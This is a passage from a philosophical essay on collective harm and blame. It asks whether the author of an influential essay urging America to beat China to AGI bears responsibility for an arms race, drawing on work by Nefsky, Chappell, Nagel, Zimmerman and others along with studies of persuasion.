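Kagan imagines a village where everyone takes one fish too many and the stock collapses. He assumes that at some point a single fish made the difference. Nefsky, whose theory of helping gives weight to acts that make no difference, objects that there may be no exact threshold for one act to cross, because there may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't (quoted in Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, 2013).

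The problem is harder when the harm is a feeling. Suppose a torture machine has a thousand switches, and each adds so little current that the victim can't feel the difference. Kagan argues that such a machine is impossible. If we ask the victim after each switch whether it hurts, the answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it must change at some switch, and the victim must feel the difference that switch makes. The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain always seems to leave a heap, yet if we keep going there is no heap left. Venkatesh reports Nefsky's reply that such a puzzle needs to be solved and can't be used as a proof.

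Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly supports each side. The leading theories of vagueness all imply that there is a threshold in such cases, as Kagan's argument requires, but it may not be one that anyone can perceive. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold need not cause any morally relevant harm.

Chappell thinks the vagueness is only in our words. It may be unclear when a fish population stops being "healthy", but each fish will have a definite number of offspring. Each fish taken either makes the population slightly worse at replenishing itself or has some chance of making it much worse. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) extends this into a general diagnosis of mistakes about collective harm, which Chappell defends at more length in "There Is No Problem of Collective Harm". People round a tiny chance down to zero, or say that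 a system responds only to large changes, forgetting that enough small changes make a large one. Once we correct such mistakes, Chappell argues, no cases remain in which many acts do harm together but none of them makes any difference, even in expectation.

Chappell's answer is more convincing for an arms race than for pain. Hostility between governments may have no exact threshold, but it is bad mostly because it raises the risk of something else, such as a war or a skipped safety test. An increase in risk can be bad even if nobody notices it. So although it matters whether a victim can feel the current, nobody in Beijing has to feel the difference between 29 hawkish essays and 30 for the extra essay to make things worse.

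Even if Chappell is right that every collective harm can be traced to small differences and small chances, some of these may be extremely small. If someone else was certain to do the same thing in the author's place, the author makes no expected difference, as in the case of George and the weapons laboratory.

### A programme that comes a month early

An essay could also do harm without determining whether something happens. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky reports an argument by Budolfson about driving. If your Sunday drive pushes the world's emissions past a dangerous point, other people's emissions would have pushed them past it a tiny fraction of a second later anyway, so your drive did no harm worth mentioning.

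The same reasoning is much weaker for essays, because far fewer people write influential ones than drive cars. If Washington was going to start a national AGI programme anyway, an essay might have brought it forward by weeks or months. Again with invented numbers, suppose that starting a year earlier would leave people less prepared and raise the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one percentage point. Starting a month earlier would then raise it by a twelfth of a point. If the essay had a 10% chance of bringing the programme forward by a month, its expected effect would be

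0.1 × 1/12 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 83 deaths.

The programme in this example is certain to happen, so the essay makes no difference to whether there is a race, but the essay's expected effect is still terrible. A drive in an SUV, by comparison, does about a dollar's worth of expected harm, according to an estimate by the philosopher John Broome that Venkatesh cites.

A delay can also turn into a cancellation. Nefsky points out that if the world's emissions peaked just as they reached a dangerous level, each drive would have made a difference, because without it, emissions would never have reached that level. She thinks this coincidence is very unlikely for emissions, but it seems less unlikely in politics, where enthusiasm for an idea often peaks and then fades. A proposal that isn't ready for one year's report may look out of date by the next.

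Nefsky also worries that judging acts by their expected effects condemns too much. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who hardly ever uses her old car but occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If a drive by each woman produces the same emissions and enjoyment, the expected effects are the same, so either both drives are wrong or neither is. Yet Ms Green seems to do nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a cautious official's only article about Chinese AI would be as bad as a campaigner's fiftieth if both had the same expected effect. This is less strange than treating the two drives alike, because even a cautious official needs a good reason to risk making a war more likely, though such officials often have one.

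### What experiments have found about single texts

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of how much influence one text can have. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested newspaper opinion pieces in "The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion" (2018). They recruited 3,567 members of the public and 2,169 people in or near policymaking, including journalists, academics and congressional staff. Some read one of five op-eds on topics such as tax and climate change, and the rest read none. Reading an op-ed moved people's views on its topic by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still detect an effect a month later. The public's views moved slightly more than the professionals' did.

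Half a point is a lot for one short article. The result supports the idea that a text can persuade people who already follow politics for a living. But the experimenters made sure that people saw the article, whereas an author normally has to compete for readers. They also compared reading the article with reading nothing, but an official who didn't read Aschenbrenner in the summer of 2024 would probably have read something else about China and AI.

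For "How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas" (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose at random when groups of two to five would publish stories on an agreed subject. Over the following week, the stories produced about 13,000 extra Twitter posts in the relevant policy area, equal to roughly 63% of a normal day's total. A few small outlets can therefore prompt national discussion of a subject. But discussing a policy is far from adopting it, and in each trial several outlets published together, which an author with a website can't easily arrange.

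The experiment closest to Aschenbrenner's case had the weakest result. For "Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends" (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They randomly assigned people to read one of three messages or none. One message was that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead, another was about the dangers of an arms race, and the third was about the common humanity of Americans and Chinese. Everyone then rated their agreement with two policies, investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. The messages did little to change people's answers. On average, people weakly supported both policies, and many saw no conflict between them.

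This is some evidence that, six years before the essay, a call to beat China didn't easily make the public more hawkish. But the messages were very short, and Zhang and Dafoe measured opinions only once, immediately afterwards. Someone who reads 165 pages of trend lines and military history might react differently.

We can't infer much about a handful of officials from any of the three studies. Officials have advisers, classified briefings and careers to protect, and many already had firm views on China, so a text may sway them less than it sways a survey panel. But an average effect across thousands of people hides the few who change their minds completely. Those few hardly matter in a national poll but could matter a great deal on a commission with a dozen members. A shift of half a point on a scale also matters more if it moves someone from mild opposition to mild support just before a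 vote.

There is one good experiment on whether research changes what officials do, and not just what they tell researchers. "How Research Affects Policy" (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. But reminder letters are cheap and hardly anybody objects to them, so 10% would be far too high an estimate of the chance that one essay leads a government to start a crash programme to build AGI.

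### Counting the good effects

A fair estimate also subtracts the good an essay might do from any harm. Aschenbrenner's demands for tighter security, for example, may have made a theft of dangerous technology less likely.

In the invented example, the essay's good effects could be more likely than its bad ones. Suppose a reform of laboratory security also needed 20 texts, but the author expected only 10 others to support it, again with a standard deviation of 5. A text that counted as five would be decisive about 16% of the time, against 1.7% for the racing policy with 30 other supporters. The essay's expected good and harm would then cancel out if the reform did about 11% as much good as the racing policy did harm. If everyone in Washington was already talking about beating China and few people were talking about guarding the laboratories, an essay that discussed both could have had most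 of its effect on laboratory security.

Security wasn't completely neglected, however. RAND published a detailed report, "Securing AI Model Weights" (2024), at the end of May, only days before Aschenbrenner's essay. The same reasoning also supports the critics on another point. An essay has its largest expected effect on ideas its audience hasn't already heard, whether those ideas are good or bad. Few people outside Silicon Valley had publicly proposed a national AGI programme, so one more prominent text could matter there too.

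The good effects of the security chapters don't automatically justify the chapter on China either, since Aschenbrenner could have published one without the other. He might plausibly answer that it took the threat of Chinese spying to make officials care about security. But he could have warned about theft without calling for a race to superintelligence, and it would take evidence about his readers to show that the warning wouldn't have worked without the call.

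### What a reasonable author could have expected

In June 2024, nobody knew that Ivanka Trump would share the essay or that a commission would propose a Manhattan Project for AGI, so it would be unfair to judge Aschenbrenner's decision to publish as if he had known. Most long online essays have no effect on any government. A sensible forecast of this one's influence would therefore have started low, then risen because Aschenbrenner had the background and contacts to reach officials, who were trying to make sense of ChatGPT at the time.

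A reasonable author could have treated the essay's effect on the general contest over chips, customers and military AI as close to nothing. Years of lobbying and legislation had created a large and fairly predictable surplus, as in the row of the table with 40 other texts and a standard deviation of 5. A national AGI programme had much less open support, and it was much less certain what officials would do. The essay seems to have had perhaps a few percent chance of bringing such a programme forward or making it more of a race with China, though the evidence doesn't support a more exact guess. An informed author could hardly have put the chance at one in a hundred thousand.

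If the stakes were as high as Aschenbrenner believed, even a few percent chance of tipping the balance was far too large to ignore. That chance counted in favour of publishing if an earlier American programme would have made the world safer, as he thought it would, and against publishing otherwise. If he was wrong and had good reason to know it, the near certainty of some kind of race didn't make the risk acceptable.

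## Blame for writing the essay apart from what it caused

People who take an unacceptable risk often cause no harm. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. If the pavement is empty, people can blame the driver for driving drunk, but not for a death. Failed attempts are similar. Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, imagines two assassins, Marry and Harry, who live in different universes and take the same careful aim at a man called Fred. Marry kills him, but a bird flies into the path of Harry's bullet and Fred is unharmed. Only Marry can be to blame for Fred's death, but Harry is still to blame for trying to kill him.

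Blame for an outcome, such as Fred's death, differs from blame for conduct, such as shooting at him. Blame for conduct depends on what a person did or tried to do, and on what they knew and cared about at the time. Lines 1 and 2 of the defence concern only an outcome, the race. Line 4 is the claim that nothing else about publishing the essay deserves blame, and it could be false even if the essay had no more effect on the race than Harry's bullet had on Fred.

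### Moral luck

Whether a drunk driver kills someone depends partly on who is on the pavement, which the driver can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a Control Principle, under which we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things they control. So you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes when you learn that somebody pushed her. Yet most people blame a driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk one who gets home safely, and American law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" for cases like these, in which we seem right to judge someone for something largely beyond their control.

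How we judge a political decision can depend on luck in the same way. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, signed the Munich agreement, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Nagel thinks that if Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but the agreement would not have been the great moral disaster it became. Williams made a related point about a character based on the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains, Williams thought that whether such a choice is rationally justified depends partly on luck. If Nagel and Williams are right, we may not be able to fully judge an essay about an AI race until we know how the race turns out.

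Nagel also suggests that in cases of negligence and failed attempts, people seem to multiply how much a person was at fault by how serious the outcome was. Taken literally, this would support line 4, because if the essay did no harm, one of the two numbers is zero and so is the blame. But it would also clear Harry and the drunk driver of blame, which Nagel doesn't do. He expects people still to reproach a driver who hurts nobody, though much less severely than one who hurts someone. So at least part of the blame has to come from the fault alone.

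Michael Zimmerman thinks how blameworthy a person is doesn't depend on what their act caused. In "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002), he separates the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how responsible they are). Luck affects scope, since Marry is responsible for a death and Harry isn't, but the two are equally blameworthy. In a passage that Rolffs quotes, Zimmerman writes that when we evaluate people in this way, degree "counts for everything" and scope "counts for nothing". On this view, an author whose text no official ever read could be just as blameworthy as one whose text started a race.

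Zimmerman goes further. Suppose George kills a man who insults him, and Georg would have killed another man for insulting him, but is deaf and never hears the insult. Zimmerman holds that Georg is just as blameworthy as George, although there is nothing Georg is to blame for. Many people find this hard to accept, but it shows that marginal blame, which compares an author who publishes with the same author who doesn't, depends on why the text stays unpublished. Zimmerman would think no better of the author if a thief had stolen the only copy the night before, but he might if the author had had second thoughts and deleted it. The fair comparison for Aschenbrenner is with deciding not to publish, because that was the choice he had.

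Even if scope doesn't affect how much resentment someone deserves, Rolffs argues that we care about it because it helps determine who has to put things right. Marry should turn herself in for murder and pay for the funeral, but Harry has no such obligations. Rolffs therefore distinguishes internal from external responsibility. Internal responsibility concerns only what a person wills and determines how much resentment they deserve. External responsibility concerns actions and their results and determines what the person owes. On this view, if the essay had no effect, Aschenbrenner owes nobody anything for the race, but how much resentment he deserves still depends on what he willed in writing it.

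In experiments on moral luck described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kneer and Machery found that people who compared two cases differing only in outcome tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. When each participant saw only one case, they blamed the agent more if the outcome was worse, but almost entirely because they thought that agent had been more negligent. Anyone who judges Aschenbrenner sees only one case. A reader who knows that a commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after the essay may conclude that he was careless, although the proposal is no evidence of how carefully he had thought in June.

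### Not caring enough

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) argue in *You Just Didn't Care Enough* that someone is to blame for an outcome when their poor quality of will caused it. Poor quality of will can mean malice, indifference or simply caring less than they should. Suzy throws a stone through an elderly couple's window because she dislikes them and wants to upset them. John walks past a drowning child he could easily save because he can't be bothered. Both are to blame for what happens, though John has nothing against the child. A person can even be to blame for something that never crossed their mind. If you plan a golfing weekend without once thinking of visiting your injured daughter in hospital, your failure to think of it is part of what is wrong.

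On this account, we blame people for one outcome rather than a better one. Sally cooks a chilli while looking at her phone and leaves out some ingredients. It tastes good anyway, but she is to blame for its being good rather than excellent. Similarly, an author might be to blame for a race being hostile rather than less hostile, even if a race would have happened anyway.

Gunnemyr and Touborg link a person's will to an outcome in the same way that they link causes to effects in general. A process has to connect the two, and the person's poor will has to make the outcome more secure. In one of their cases, Suzy wants a trolley to run over five people and switches it onto the left-hand track, wrongly believing that they are there. The two tracks rejoin further on, and the five are lying beyond that point, so they would have died whichever way the trolley went. Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude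 that Suzy isn't to blame for the deaths, but she could still be to blame for intending to kill the five. Similarly, officials who had already settled on a policy might quote a malicious essay in every speech without the essay making that policy any more secure.

To be to blame for an outcome, a person must also have cared too little about that outcome in particular. Suppose the broken window so upsets the old man that he has a fatal heart attack, and his daughter gives up a career as an artist in Australia to look after her mother. If Suzy wanted to upset the couple but cared as she should about their lives, she isn't to blame for the death or the lost career. The same condition applies to criticism of Aschenbrenner's investment fund. If he published partly to attract investors, that might be a fault, but that motive would make him blameworthy for a race only if it had also made him care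 too little about contributing to one.

Gunnemyr and Touborg imagine Ann, one of the three boat owners on the fragile lake, saying that her own lack of care made no difference because the other two didn't care. Gunnemyr and Touborg reply that to say this, Ann has to treat the others' carelessness as fixed and her own as something that could have been different. Each of the others has to treat Ann's carelessness as fixed and their own as changeable, so the three excuses can't all hold from a single point of view. Ann does concede at the start that she may be to blame for using the paint, though not for the death of the lake. Anyone who uses the full defence of the essay can't make the same concession about publishing, because of line 4.

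Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, leaves out quality of will. He follows a widespread view that people are to blame for a bad enough outcome if they voluntarily contributed to it and could have foreseen and avoided doing so. The contribution can be causal under Wright's test, so a surplus text counts. It can also be knowingly being part of a group activity that does the harm, an idea he takes from Robert Goodin. He also cites a weaker condition from Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, under which it may be enough that the act was a potential cause. That would extend blame to people whose texts could have contributed to a race but didn't.

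Torpman argues that we have a reason to avoid such blame, and a reason not to risk contributing to a harm when we can't tell whether our act would contribute. Other considerations can outweigh both. Suppose a builder will fall from a scaffold unless you and four other bystanders all steady it, and you know the other four won't help. Torpman thinks you still have a reason to step in, because otherwise your choice is part of what makes the builder fall, but the danger to you outweighs that reason.

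### Three authors of the same text

Three hypothetical authors live in otherwise identical worlds, and each publishes the same essay arguing that America must beat China to AGI. Walter knows how dangerous a race would be but wants one anyway because it would make him rich. Colin doesn't want a race, but he sees that the essay might make one worse and doesn't care. Sarah has studied the evidence carefully, reasonably believes that the race will happen regardless, and writes to make it safer.

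If the essay makes the race worse, Gunnemyr and Touborg would blame both Walter and Colin for making it worse. If it has no effect, they can't blame either of them for the race. Walter is then like Harry, whose bullet hit the bird, and Colin is like the driver who found the pavement empty. Colin isn't excused if the race was settled but he didn't know it. A drunk driver is just as reckless on a road the police have closed if he doesn't know it's closed.

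It is harder to say what Gunnemyr and Touborg would blame Walter for in that case. On their account, whatever we blame someone for has to be worse than the alternative, and if the essay changed nothing, publishing it was no worse for the world than not publishing it. They could say that he is to blame for what he intended, as Suzy is at the switch. Or they could say that it is bad in itself to expose people to what looks like a serious risk, which would apply to Colin as well.

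Sarah cares as much as she should, so on their account she isn't to blame even if her essay makes the race worse. But this depends on how she came to believe that the race was settled. That belief is very convenient for her, because she has an essay to publish. If she accepted it without much thought because she cared too little about being wrong, she is more like the parent who went golfing.

Sarah is more open to blame under Torpman's conditions, because she could believe that the race is settled and still expect to contribute to it. If she thinks that officials have already made up their minds, she has no reason to expect her essay to contribute. But she may think the race is settled only because dozens of other people are writing similar essays and officials are reading them all. Then she can foresee that her essay will be one of the causes, though not a necessary one, and she needs a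 justification for writing it. Making the race safer could be a good one.

Torpman's stated conditions for blame leave out justification. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life causes the loss of the leg voluntarily, foreseeably and avoidably, but no sensible person blames the surgeon. Torpman allows that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to contribute, so it would be natural to add that a contributor isn't to blame when they do.

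### Expecting to have an effect

Someone who writes 165 pages about what Washington should do probably expects, or at least hopes, to change policy, so they can't easily claim that they published because they knew it would change nothing. They can say so afterwards if the essay fails, but that is like Harry pointing to the bird.

Some authors have other aims, such as putting a forecast on record. Others publish because they have a small chance of influencing policy, just as people vote without expecting to decide an election. This is reasonable, but an author who thinks a small chance of improving policy is worth months of work can't dismiss a similar chance of making it worse as too small to consider.

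The best reply is that someone can hope to change how a race is run without expecting to affect whether it happens, like a person who campaigns for crash barriers at a motor race. Much of Aschenbrenner's essay fits this description, since he expected a government programme in any case and asked for secure laboratories and a lead long enough to allow a pause. But he also urged the United States to win.

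This reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot. Stolen research, skipped safety tests and mutual suspicion are all part of how a race is run, so an author who expects to influence how it is run has to consider that the essay might make them worse. The author can no longer claim to have known that the essay would change nothing, and must instead claim to have had good reason to think it would change things for the better. That may well be true, but it is a justification for having an effect, and showing that the race was inevitable doesn't establish it.

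### Forecasting what one wants

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, mostly praised a later document about AI and national security but thought it shared a fault with *Situational Awareness*. Both seemed to present things their authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that they were good ideas, as if trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. In another discussion, *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment*, a contributor suggested *Situational Awareness* and "race dynamics" as a possible case, with a question mark and credit to Jan Kulveit.

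If an author calls a race inevitable in order to bring it about, the author must think that it isn't inevitable yet. Such an author can't use inevitability as an excuse, and has also misled readers, which is a fault even if none of them believed the claim. But an author who sincerely believed the forecast might write the same sentences. People can welcome what they predict, and they often argue for the merits of something they think is coming so that others will prepare for it. So predicting a race while arguing for it is some evidence that an author hoped to be influential, and much weaker evidence of bad faith. The commenter was describing an impression of the writing and didn't claim to know anyone's intentions.

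The complaint better supports a milder criticism. Telling depositors that their bank is about to fail may cause it to fail, whereas a farmer's forecast doesn't affect the weather. Someone who makes predictions to people who can fulfil them should consider what effect the predictions might have. An author who doesn't bother to do so is closer to Colin than to Sarah, even if the forecast is sincere.

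### If the essay had no effect

If the essay changed nothing, nobody can blame its author for the race or ask the author to help repair the damage. But Walter would still be to blame for trying to start something terrible, and Colin for gambling with other people's safety. Only Sarah would be blameless for publishing. She would be blameless even if her essay had unexpectedly done harm, because she took care and had good reasons. The fact that the race was inevitable helps her only because she had good grounds for believing it was.

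Aschenbrenner's published views count against comparing him with Walter. He wrote that a close race was the most dangerous situation of all, and wanting America to win because it seems safer is different from wanting a dangerous race. He doesn't quite match Sarah either, because he treated the date of an American programme as open and thought earlier was better. It is much harder to tell from the text whether he gave enough thought to the risk that his essay would make the race worse, since people don't always write down the risks they considered. Notes or letters from before June 2024 about how officials in Washington and Beijing might react to the China chapter would be better evidence than anything that happened afterwards.
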